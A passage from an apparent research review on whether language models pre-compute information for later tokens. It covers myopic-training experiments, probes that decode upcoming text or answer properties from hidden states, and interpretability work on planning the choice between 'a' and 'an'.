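They then limited the numbers to five digits and padded them with zeros to a length of five or ten. Padding zeros are easy to predict, so the model can use those positions for other work. With the longer padding, the normal model improved to 99% on the product of two five-digit numbers, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. This fits the prediction in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* that models will use most of their computation at easy tokens to prepare for later ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the myopic model got worse because attention had more trouble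 finding the relevant digits in a longer input.

### What ordinary text loses

These tasks show that the later signal can matter a great deal, but they were designed, or at least chosen, to need it. The effect was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained four versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million 64-token passages from MS MARCO, a reading comprehension dataset. The normal model reached a loss of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for the myopic model and 5.33 for a model that could not read any earlier position.

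The myopia gap was therefore 0.12, which means the myopic model's probability for the correct token was typically about 11% lower. Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 in normal training and by 1.93 in myopic training, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context without any signal from later tokens.

To measure the local myopia bonus, they trained a fourth network to predict only the current token while reading the normal model's frozen past states. Its loss was 3.26, a bonus of 0.02. Helping later positions thus seems to have reduced the normal model's accuracy on the current token very little, although a better-trained fourth network might have shown a somewhat larger bonus.

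The gap between the models also changed along the passage. On a sample of text from books, the myopic model was more accurate than the normal one at the start, where there was little earlier text to draw on and it could use all its computation for the current prediction. It soon fell behind as the amount of earlier text grew. One would expect this pattern if the normal model gives up a little accuracy early and gains it back later.

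Pre-caching also seems to depend on model size. Wu and colleagues ran both kinds of training on the Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. They concluded that pre-caching becomes significant in the larger models.

The Pythia result is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because all the models started from normally trained checkpoints, so any pre-caching was in place before the myopic run began. Some of it may have survived, which would make the measured gap too small. Or the larger models may have had more to rebuild once the later signal disappeared, which would exaggerate the effect of size. Batch size also differed between models. Each was trained on ten million passages, but in batches of 512 for the smallest and 64 for the largest, so the largest received eight times as many weight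 updates.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports the same trend in informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Researchers trained four normal and four myopic transformers with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, tuning the settings for each type separately. The myopic models performed only minimally worse at 117 million parameters, and the gap grew with size. The post gives no figures and cautions against treating the experiments as strong evidence. Still, the experiments make it less likely that the Pythia trend came entirely from the checkpoints.

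All the GPT-2 and Pythia training runs used 64-token passages. A commercial break 120 words after its cue would never share a passage with it, so these runs could not have rewarded or penalised preparing for the break. They measure pre-caching over a few dozen tokens. The normal model's advantage was still growing as the preceding text got longer, so it might be larger over longer stretches, or it might level off.

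### Competition between the present and the future

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) address the same question by keeping the training signal from later tokens and having it act on a separate part of the model. If current and later predictions compete for space in a standard transformer's hidden states, separating them should lower the loss.

One model inserts an extra prediction token after every real token and makes its predictions only at these extra tokens. Their hidden states become unavailable to later positions after 64 tokens, while the states at real tokens remain available throughout. Losses far ahead in the text can therefore shape the real-token states, but the prediction-token states are shaped mostly by the immediate loss.

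The separated design had a lower loss at all five model sizes tested. The improvement was 0.042 at 53 million parameters (from 3.107 to 3.065) and rose steadily to 0.068 at 1.68 billion (from 2.458 to 2.390). Each result comes from a single run, but the advantage was also clear in a check with three random seeds at 131 million parameters.

The extra tokens also add computation, so Monea and colleagues trained a control model that had the same additional step but used the same states for prediction and long-term storage. The control improved on the standard model by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. The separated design's improvement grew from 0.042 to 0.068, staying about 0.02 above the control's at every size. Separation therefore seems to help, but the benefit did not grow with scale.

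The researchers then measured the training signal directly by comparing the gradient from a position's own loss with the gradient from losses up to 512 tokens later. At every distance, real-token states in the separated model received relatively more gradient from later losses than states in the standard model did, and prediction-token states received relatively less. The separated model also relied more on what it stored, since limiting long-term storage to the most recent 64 tokens increased its loss 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the control's.

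The steady advantage of 0.02 happens to match the local myopia bonus in GPT-2. The two figures measure different things, since the bonus covers only current predictions and the separated design can also improve later ones. But both suggest that, in models of up to one or two billion parameters, preparing for later tokens slightly but measurably worsens current predictions.

### Which features depend on the later signal

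The total loss doesn't show which features the training signal from later tokens builds. Rofin and colleagues began with two small tasks in which they knew what a model would have to compute. Each sequence has ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten tokens that depend on the first ten. In Majority, the last ten tokens all repeat the most frequent token in the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often came straight after "A".

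Conditioned Majority needs two steps of attention, one more than Majority, which only has to count the tokens. In the first step, the model records at each position whether the previous token was "A". In the second, later positions collect the tokens that came right after an "A". During the random stretch, this record doesn't help predict the next token, because random tokens can't be predicted.

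They used myopic training to block the training signal from later tokens, and untied training to block weight sharing. In untied training, the first ten positions use one set of weights and the rest use another. In Majority, all four combinations got the first dependent token right at least 96% of the time. In Conditioned Majority, the two normally trained versions scored 99% and 100%, but both myopic versions scored 76%. Weight sharing could not make up for the missing signal, because information about the previous token didn't help with the immediate prediction at any position.

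Probes of the random stretch showed a contribution from both routes. The useless features were weakest in models that had neither the later signal nor shared weights, and restoring either one made them easier to read. In Majority, the shared signal accounted for most of the "most frequent token so far" feature until the tenth token, where the feature became useful and the direct signal took over. (They found contributions from both routes in a model trained on Othello as well.)

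To attribute a feature to one part of the signal, Rofin and colleagues train each model twice. After the first run, they fit a linear probe w that reads the feature from the finished model's hidden states. They then repeat the run exactly, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, and track the mismatch

R = ½(w · r − w · r*)²

where r is the hidden state at that point in training and r* is the state in the finished model. At every step, they calculate how far the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the update would each reduce the mismatch. Added up over the whole run, these amounts estimate how much each part did to build the feature.

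For a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, training without the signal from later tokens raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Yet probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model, and in the normal model the direct signal contributed far more to these features than the pre-cached signal did. Grammar helps predict the next word almost everywhere, so it makes sense that a model can learn it without the signal from later positions.

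The feature that behaved differently was how far into the original story each token had been, which varied because the training passages were 64-token pieces cut from random places in the stories. In the two middle layers, the pre-cached signal contributed more to this feature than the direct signal did, and its influence appeared partway through training. Of everything the researchers tested in language, this feature is the closest to a coming commercial break, since the stage a story has reached affects many later words a little. But it is only one feature in one very small model, and the features they tested don't account for most of the difference in loss.

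### Why the two gaps differ

The gap on TinyStories was 0.76, more than six times the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2. A gap of 0.76 means that the myopic model typically gave the correct token less than half the probability that the normal model did. The experiments differed in several ways, so the two gaps don't by themselves show that the smaller model relied more on the later signal than GPT-2 did.

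| | GPT-2 experiment | TinyStories experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Text | MS MARCO | Children's stories |
| Layers and width | 12 layers, 768 numbers per state | 4 layers, 128 numbers per state |
| Training passages | 4.6 million, seen once | 256,000, seen about four times |
| Weight updates | About 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Passage length | 64 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Where the signal stops | Before the key and value weights | After the key and value weights |
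| Normal loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |

Where each method stops the signal may matter most. Wu and colleagues stop it at the earlier hidden state, before the model multiplies that state by the key and value weights. They explain in an appendix that this is a choice, and that they treat these weights as part of the position that does the reading. A later error can still improve the weights, so the model can learn what to look for in past states and what to copy from them.

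Rofin and colleagues present their procedure as the same method, but they describe stopping the signal after the model has computed the keys and values. An error at a later token can then adjust the query and how the model uses the information it receives, but not the weights that turn a past state into a key and a value. Those weights are trained only through each position's attention to itself.

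In "The flights the airline was canceling were full", predicting "were" depends on the plural "flights". If the training signal is cut at the input to the value weights, an error on "were" still reaches those weights and can train them to pass on whether a noun is plural. If it is cut at their output, the error doesn't reach them, and they learn to pass on whatever helps when "flights" attends to itself. The second cut makes the model less able to learn how to use context, in addition to removing the reward for preparing for later tokens.

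This probably explains a good part of the larger gap, but this is an inference, because neither paper compares the two cuts on the same model and data. The stricter cut doesn't disable attention altogether, since myopic models could still count tokens from earlier positions in the Majority task. But that task has only three possible tokens, and copying them is much simpler than extracting the right detail from a sentence.

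The data may also have contributed. Children's stories keep returning to the same few characters and objects, so losing access to context could do more damage than it does in MS MARCO passages. The TinyStories models also had far less training, and the myopic ones might have narrowed the gap with more training. The losses are not on the same scale either, because the texts and their tokenization differ.

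The effect of model size is harder to judge. The Pythia results suggest that smaller models have smaller gaps, which would make 0.76 in such a tiny model even more surprising. But a model with only four layers can do less computation at each position, so it might depend more on work done at earlier ones. Training one model on the same stories with each cut, along with a version that can't read earlier positions at all, would separate these explanations. Until someone does this, 0.12 is the better estimate of how much pre-caching alone helps a small language model, because the cut used to measure it removes less besides pre-caching.

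### Later effects and look-ahead in a larger model

Retraining a large model twice to trace its features would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues used a cheaper approximation on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They started with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into thousands of separate components, many of which have short descriptions in words. For each feature, they found passages where it was most active, switched it off at that token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then calculated the ratio

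Q = total change in the later predictions / change in the immediate prediction

A high Q suggests that a feature serves later tokens, and a low Q suggests that it serves the next one. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, as expected, since "An" tightly limits the next word. A feature for class and method definitions in code had a Q of more than 13,000. Features related to code, mathematics and the structure of text were unusually common at both extremes. Many elements of code matter immediately, while others, such as the opening of a definition, affect what is allowed many tokens later.

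The researchers then asked whether the features that affect later tokens are also the ones that let a probe predict those tokens. They trained a linear map to predict a token up to five places beyond the next one from a single hidden state, and measured how closely each feature lined up with the directions the map used most. The correlation between Q and this alignment was negative at every distance, so features that mattered more for later tokens tended to contribute less to predicting them linearly. If pre-caching explained this kind of look-ahead, the correlation should have been positive.

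Rofin and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence that people can decode upcoming words from a hidden state largely because those words depend on the same features as the next one, but weaker evidence about how much pre-caching the model does. Q describes the finished model, and using it to infer what happened during training assumes that the model already predicts its data perfectly. A feature can also be very useful later without identifying any particular word. For example, the opening of a definition changes what the model should expect for many lines, but does little to help a linear map predict the token five places ahead.

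The measurement of Q covered only the ten tokens after the feature was active, and the linear map reached at most six tokens ahead. Neither would have detected a feature at "Still to come" that only signaled a break 120 words later.

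## What can be read from hidden states about later text

Researchers who want to read more than a few tokens ahead from a hidden state usually try to predict something coarser than exact words, such as how long an answer will be or what kind of event comes next in a story. They often succeed, but it is harder to say how much their predictions improve on what anyone could predict from the earlier text.

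### Reading a token several steps ahead

To train a probe to predict the token k steps ahead (k = 1 is the ordinary next token), a researcher runs a language model over many texts. At each position, the researcher saves the hidden state from one layer and pairs it with the token k places later. The simplest probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the language model's. The researcher then tests the probe on texts it has not seen.

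Some words are so common that guessing them is often correct, so the probe should at least beat a baseline that uses only word frequencies. A baseline that predicts from the last word or two is harder to beat. The hardest to beat uses all of the earlier text but not the model's hidden states.

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made this kind of probing popular with *Future Lens*. They tried to predict the later output of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, from a single hidden state. They trained linear probes on 100,000 tokens from the Pile, a large, varied text collection, and tested them on another 1,000. They used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable passages.

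They also transplanted hidden states. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers copied the hidden state at "in" into an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checked whether the model still produced "New York City". In the most successful version, they replaced the words of the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out the original continuation. The table shows how often each method matched GPT-J's own prediction, using the best layer.

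| Method | Second token ahead | Third token ahead | Fourth token ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to the later hidden state | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant into a fixed prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant into a trained prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

The transplants do about as well at four tokens as at two, or even better, because the procedure supplies the words in between. To test for "City", it adds "New York" to the unrelated prompt. The later figures therefore measure what the hidden state and a few correct words predict together. The linear maps get only the hidden state, and their accuracy roughly halves over the same distance.

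The trained prompt was more than twice as accurate as a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. That is a weak baseline for a method that is given several of the intervening words. A better baseline would keep the trained prompt and the intervening words but leave out the transplanted state.

The best-known example appears on the project page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (2023). After "Marty McFly from", some of GPT-J's hidden states decode to the whole phrase "Back to the Future". But a state that identifies the film also helps to predict the next word, "Back", so the example fits the breadcrumbs explanation at least as well as pre-caching.

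In ordinary text, information about exact upcoming words fades quickly with distance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on text that three open models, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, generated from passages of the Pile. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies at any layer, even with five guesses. The training set had only 1,000 passages, and each probe had far more weights than there were tokens to train on, so the probes could have missed a weak signal. But similar probes could read a rhyme about eight tokens ahead in a couplet, so distance alone doesn't explain the result.

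In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the reasoning that models write before they answer. They mainly tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that they had trained with reinforcement learning on 12 tasks. For each of the next two tokens, a probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time. They included it less often for later tokens. The probes could predict further ahead only in tasks such as counting digits, where the reasoning follows a repetitive format.

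### Properties of a whole answer

Even if the exact words are out of reach, a hidden state might contain information about the answer as a whole. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested this at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced a single token. They used four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with the base versions of the same models. Their probes, small networks with one hidden layer, predicted six things:

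- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be right
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The probes' predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the actual values in the instruction-tuned models, and less strongly in the base models. On the other four tasks, the probes beat random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for the animal, 20% for the chosen option and 50% for the last two. They also worked on datasets they had not been trained on, though less accurately. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did far worse than the probes.

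Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt, but beating random guessing is weak evidence for this. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" usually needs a longer answer than a request for a capital city, and a program that counted words and looked for "why" could pick up some of that difference. The researchers also had the models always choose the most likely token, so the prompt determined the response. Some function of the prompt would therefore predict every property of the response perfectly. The question is how much of that function the model had already computed when it finished reading the prompt.

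Later studies compare probes with predictors that see only the prompt. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports how well a linear probe on the hidden state predicts the length of Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to grade-school maths problems. Always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary reduced the error to 50.5, and the probe reduced it to 42.3. Simple features of the prompt were enough to achieve half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess.

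The same paper estimates how well any such predictor could do. The model chose its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt led to solutions of different lengths. Even a prediction based on the model's other solutions to the same problem would have been off by about 34.8 tokens. The probe achieved 69% of the possible reduction in error, from 58.7 to 34.8 tokens, while the regression on the prompt achieved 34%. Information about length seems to be more accessible in the hidden state than in the surface features of the prompt.

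A control for prompt length alone is easier to pass. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested whether a model's hidden state before it writes a program can predict whether the program will pass its tests. The score is the chance that a predictor ranks a random passing case above a random failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. Prompt length scored 0.657 and the hidden state scored 0.881. Removing everything in the hidden state that varied linearly with prompt length lowered its score to 0.842. This rules out length as the main explanation, but the prompt's wording could still reveal that a task is hard.

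The advantage can disappear when the baseline includes the wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares hidden states with several features of the question. For predicting whether the answer would be correct, the hidden states added at most 3 percentage points to the best of these baselines, which was within the noise. For predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, they added 7.4 points over a baseline using the question's vocabulary, and 9.6 points on questions about events after the model's training data ended. One would expect this difference because the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, while whether an answer is correct depends partly on facts outside the model.

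Dong and colleagues also probed for two of their properties throughout the response. The probes were accurate at the start, less accurate in the middle and accurate again near the end. They suggest that a model first sets an overall direction, then concentrates on the next few words, then settles the outcome. But they trained these probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt. If the model represents the same information differently in the middle of a response, the probes would miss it even though it was still there.

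### The next paragraph and the next event

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover an entire upcoming paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's hidden states at the paragraph break before it. In one method, they copied the states into an almost empty prompt and let the model continue. In the other, they used a linear map to convert the states into a vector that a separate program could turn into text.

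As baselines, they had the model write from an almost empty prompt, revealing either nothing or the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph, and measured how similar in meaning the result was to the original. Similarity was 0.20 with nothing revealed and 0.50 with five tokens. The transplant scored 0.43, the linear map 0.55, and the model with its full context 0.82. The hidden states at the break therefore helped the model reproduce the paragraph's meaning about as well as its first five tokens did.

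They recovered mostly the subject. A language model judged 76% of the linear map's paragraphs to be in at least a related field, compared with 51% when ten tokens were revealed. Only 3% shared a moderate amount of detail with the original, compared with 17% when five tokens were revealed. But texts usually stay on their subject from one paragraph to the next, so a state that recorded only what the last paragraph was about would do well on the first measure. No baseline had access to the last paragraph without the whole context.

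The same problem affects their attempt to recover an outline of the whole document from the hidden states just after the prompt, because the prompts already gave the title and the topics to cover. The decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately 54% of the time but shared even minimal detail only 24% of the time.

A change of subject makes a better test. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write a paragraph on one topic and then a paragraph on an unrelated one, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. They transplanted hidden states from the ten tokens on either side of the break and compared the text the model then generated with the second paragraph. Across 20 pairs of topics, the similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The researchers call the model relatively myopic because it seems to retrieve information about the next topic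 only when that information is needed. The method may exaggerate this, since a state copied from the middle of a sentence is likely to make the model finish that sentence first.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured distance within stories in events (*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*). They asked four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters to "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model found 23,355 significant events in them, about 12 per story. It labelled each event as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world, and an event could have more than one label.

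At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of events that had not yet begun. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards ranking true cases above false ones. The baselines were a constant guess and predictors that used a separate text-embedding model's numerical summary of the story so far. These are the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels.

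| Model | Constant guess | Best of the two main text predictors | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

The probes beat the constant guess for at least the next four events in all four models, but they reliably beat the text predictors only for the next event. For that event, the text alone provided between 57% and 81% of the improvement over the constant guess. A story about a family quarrel, for example, tends to have more events between characters throughout, which a reader can predict from the opening alone. A better text predictor might narrow the gap further. Still, the probes' advantage for the next event is the clearest evidence so far that hidden states contain accessible information about a coming development beyond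 what a general summary of the text provides.

### Routes the model did not take

A model might represent several possible endings of a text before it starts to write one. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Internal Planning in Language Models* by compressing groups of hidden states into a small set of codes, then measuring the mutual information between codes for the prompt and codes for later parts of the output. They did not train a probe to predict later text. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its absolute size depends on the compression, so they compared values only within each experiment.

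Researchers trained small transformers, the size of the smallest GPT-3 model, on two artificial tasks. The first task was to continue sentences from an invented grammar. In models trained only to predict the next token, the hidden states contained the most information about the next token, and about a fifth as much about the token ten positions after it. The second task was to find a path between two nodes in a network, given a list of its connections. In this task, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate node on a short path than about the first. A model that worked backwards from the goal would show this pattern, but the researchers also suggest that the later node may be less uncertain. How far ahead a model's hidden states are informative therefore seems to depend heavily on what the task requires.

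Each network had two correct paths and one decoy that shared no intermediate nodes. When the model gave a correct path, the researchers measured how much information its earlier states contained about the other correct path, relative to the decoy. The ratio was 7.60 for short paths, where the model was right 92% of the time, and 1.45 for long paths, where it was right 60% of the time. So the states distinguished a path the model could have taken from one that would have failed.

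Measuring mutual information avoids the risk that a probe learns to predict the answer itself, but it doesn't show that the model computed anything about later text in advance. If both halves of a text are about the same subject, their codes will share information even if the model did no such computation.

### How many numbers it takes to summarise the past

Each of these studies looks for one chosen feature of the future text. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) instead examines a model's predictions across many pasts and many futures at once.

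A language model's predictions can be arranged in a huge table. Each row is a history (some opening text), and each column pairs a possible continuation with a candidate for the token after it. Each entry is the score the model gives that token after reading the history and then the continuation, where the score is the token's log probability minus the average log probability over the vocabulary. A row therefore shows how one history affects the model's predictions across possible continuations. If the columns included every continuation up to 100 tokens long, a row would contain all the information needed to generate the next 100 tokens.

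The rank of the table is the smallest number of patterns needed to build every row by adding them in different proportions. If the rank is r, r numbers are enough to describe any history. If all that mattered about a transcript was whether it contained "Still to come", there would be only two kinds of row, so the rank would be at most 2. If 30 yes-or-no facts mattered, and each added its own fixed amounts to the scores, there would be more than a billion kinds of history, but the rank would be at most 31.

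Golowich and colleagues computed parts of this table for a range of open models, with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations, and found that they were close to low-rank. With the patterns ranked from largest to smallest, the size of the i-th fell roughly as 1/i^0.536 for OLMo-7b, and this rate barely changed as the table grew. If the exponent stays above 0.5, the number of patterns needed for a given accuracy stays bounded however large the table gets. Before training, OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.374, so the structure isn't built into the architecture, and it appeared early in training.

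They also used this structure to generate text. They wrote one history's row as a weighted combination of the rows of unrelated histories, some of them nonsense. They then generated a continuation of the first history by running OLMo-1b only on the unrelated histories and combining its scores with the same weights. Over 15 tokens, the total divergence from the model's real predictions was 4.95, compared with 6.55 for an earlier checkpoint of the same model and 14.41 for a variant of the method based on single-token predictions. Weights that capture a history's effect on a set of continuations therefore also work on a new continuation.

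This is evidence for something like an approximate belief state, because a limited set of numbers about the past predicts many different futures fairly well. It also partly answers the objection that a passage trivially contains all the information in it, since these numbers predict the scores by simple addition and multiplication. But the table describes only the model's outputs, and a transformer could produce these by going back to the earlier text each time.

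The summary may not be very compact either. If the pattern sizes followed the OLMo-7b curve exactly in an unlimited table, the first 500 patterns would leave about 60% of the table's total squared size unexplained. Reducing that to 10% would take tens of trillions of patterns. Because the approximation is good on average, it could also leave out a fact that matters at only one position, such as a break due in 120 words.

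### Why readable does not mean planned

A sequence can be easy to predict far ahead because it is regular. If a model is counting "1, 2, 3", a probe can read the current number and add eight to get the number eight places later. If each sequence repeats its own number, a probe can predict all the later numbers perfectly from the current one. Neither case requires the model to compute anything about the future.

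This possibility complicates the results of Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of random British adults, one after another. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 guesses, each with a different starting height. They then used a regression on the hidden state to predict the output eight tokens ahead, almost three guesses later. The share of variation the regression explained rose over the course of the sequences, to nearly 80% for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen.

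Yan and colleagues' theory predicts this rise. They argue that a human-written prompt is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so the model's early plans keep shifting. In their account, the plans settle as the context fills with the model's own text, and earlier states then predict later output better.

A simpler explanation is that the sequences became repetitive. The prompt asked for random guesses, but the models always chose the most likely token, which often leads to loops. If the guesses had been independent, the text so far would not have predicted them. The paper describes no baseline using only the earlier guesses and no separate test sequences. Without separate test sequences, overfitting is hard to rule out, because a regression with thousands of inputs can fit 69 examples very closely by chance. A growing pattern in the numbers would explain why the fit improved over time, which overfitting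 alone does not.

Xu and colleagues had models say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times, and found that probes could predict how long the reasoning would be. The models counted the digits one by one, so longer inputs led to longer reasoning, and a probe needed only the input's length to make the prediction. Probes couldn't read the answer until the end. The probability they gave the right answer was 0.51 after the second-to-last digit, no better than guessing, and 0.97 after the last. In another task, the length of the reasoning depended on the route between two points rather than the size of the input, and the probes predicted that length poorly.

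On commonsense questions, probes could sometimes read the answer near the start of the reasoning. But these early readings were less accurate than the model's answers with reasoning turned off. Xu and colleagues think the readings reflect a rough first impression of the question rather than a worked-out solution.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims that a successful probe can seem to support at once: that a hidden state contains information about a possible future, that the model actively constructed that future, and that the information influenced what the model did. Even the first claim requires ruling out that the probe recovered its target from the prompt, the model's visible choice or the list of options.

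An early version of one of Sion's experiments shows how easily the last of these can happen. The experiment was meant to test whether a model represented the outcome of a path it had not chosen, but a probe that could identify the chosen option could sometimes get the right answer by elimination, without any information about the unchosen path.

Sion then built pairs of worlds to prevent this. In both worlds, the model chose option A over B and C. B led onwards in one world and C in the other. Sion checked that the model's vectors for B and C were identical in both worlds. Any decoder that used only those vectors and the model's choice had to give the same answer both times, so it could be right only half the time. A better score would have to come from something else in the hidden states. The probe scored 52.1%, not significantly better than chance.

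Sion doesn't conclude that the model had no representation of the unchosen paths. The probe's failure shows only that this probe could not find one at the place tested in this model. Similarly, the failure of linear probes at eight tokens ahead doesn't show that the information is absent, because it could be spread over several positions or stored in a form that a linear map can't read.

Information that can be read from hidden states does not necessarily affect the output. To test whether it does, Jung and colleagues took the direction in OLMo's hidden states that best predicted an event between characters and added it at every step while the model wrote new stories. At a moderately high strength, adding the direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. In a smaller trial with Gemma, whose hidden states had predicted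 the next event best, both adding and subtracting the direction lowered the share at high strengths, and much of the text became incoherent.

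## Whether models use what they represent about later words

Dong and colleagues could predict from a model's hidden state at the end of a prompt which animal it would put in a story. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a similar experiment that also altered the hidden states. The researchers gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. In some of the models, a probe again predicted the animal fairly well. The researchers then paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced the hidden states at the end of one prompt, at every layer, with those from the end of the other. If those states had determined the choice, the model should have switched to the other animal. Every model tested did so less than 10% of the time, and the original animal usually still appeared.

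The model could still attend to the rest of the original prompt, so this doesn't prove that the states at the end had no influence. But anyone relying on the probe alone would have greatly overestimated their influence.

### Forward and backward planning

The same paper counts a representation of a later word as a plan only if it both produces that word (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably involves only forward planning. A model may represent "Austin" after reading "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model doesn't need "Austin" to choose "is", because "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" whatever the city was called. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", "an" is right only because "accountant" comes after it.

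Next-token training rewards backward planning more directly than the other kind of foresight, though backward planning sounds more demanding. Representing "accountant" helps the model predict the very next token. Retrieving "Austin" at "Texas" doesn't help it predict "is", so any reward for retrieving it that early has to come from a later position, as in pre-caching.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

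To test the smallest case of backward planning, the researchers wrote 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 353 calling for "a" and 105 for "an". They gave these descriptions to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All the models got at least 80% of the "a" cases right, which is easy because "a" is much more common than "an". The two smallest models never chose "an". The 4-billion and 8-billion models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14-billion model got more than 80%.

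The small models often represented the answer but did not use it. In a second task, the models had to complete sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The smallest ones wrote "are" where "is" was needed, then correctly gave the number as 1.

The researchers looked for the missing link using transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder replaces the small network inside each layer and splits that network's computation into many features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either promoted "accountant" or responded mainly to passages containing that word.

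Switching these features off in cases the model had got right made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases it had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change had much effect where the right article was "a", so the models seem to produce "a" by default and use the upcoming noun only to switch to "an".

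The planning features, such as the one for "accountant", influence the choice of article mostly through later features, some of which specifically promote "an". The researchers tested whether the "accountant" feature instead raises the score for "an" directly, perhaps because the two words often go together, in which case one could object that no planning is involved. They changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, so that the change could reach the output only by the direct route. The effects became much weaker, and boosting lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. When the researchers boosted the planning features in the middle of ordinary stories, the models often produced the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it.

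Another objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. The dogs example makes this less plausible, because "is 1" is hardly a fixed phrase, and features for "1" affected the choice of "is" in much the same way. *What's the plan?* includes a control for a similar question about seven keys, four of which were lost. Changing Gemma 3 27B's hidden state at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of its answers and give the number as 1 in 58%. When the researchers left the hidden state alone and wrote "is" into the answer themselves, the model never continued with 1, so the wrong verb alone didn't cause the wrong number. This was a favourable example, though, and over the whole test set the intervention changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

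Choosing between "a" and "an" also requires knowing how the noun sounds, which text shows only indirectly. "Hour" takes "an" and "university" takes "a", despite their spelling. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied this in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained a linear classifier to detect whether a word starts with a vowel sound, using the vectors that the models start from for each token. They trained it only on words whose spelling and sound agree, but it correctly classified 129 of 132 words whose spelling and sound disagree. They also invented words by generating random vectors and adding more or less of the "vowel sound" direction. They put these words in Chinese sentences and asked the models to translate them into English. Adding more of this direction made the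 models more likely to choose "an" over "a". The models had never seen these words, so they couldn't have memorised the right article.

In that test, the noun was already in the prompt. To study ordinary English text, where the noun is still to come, Kim and Lee adapted the Future Lens method. They fitted a linear map from the hidden state where the model chooses the article to the state where it predicts the noun. In late layers, the map's top five predictions included the noun about 90% of the time, far more often than at random positions. They then used the map in reverse to find the direction in the earlier state that corresponded to a vowel sound in the coming noun. Setting the state's component along that direction to the value typical of the other article flipped 84% to 90% of the models' article choices at the best layer.

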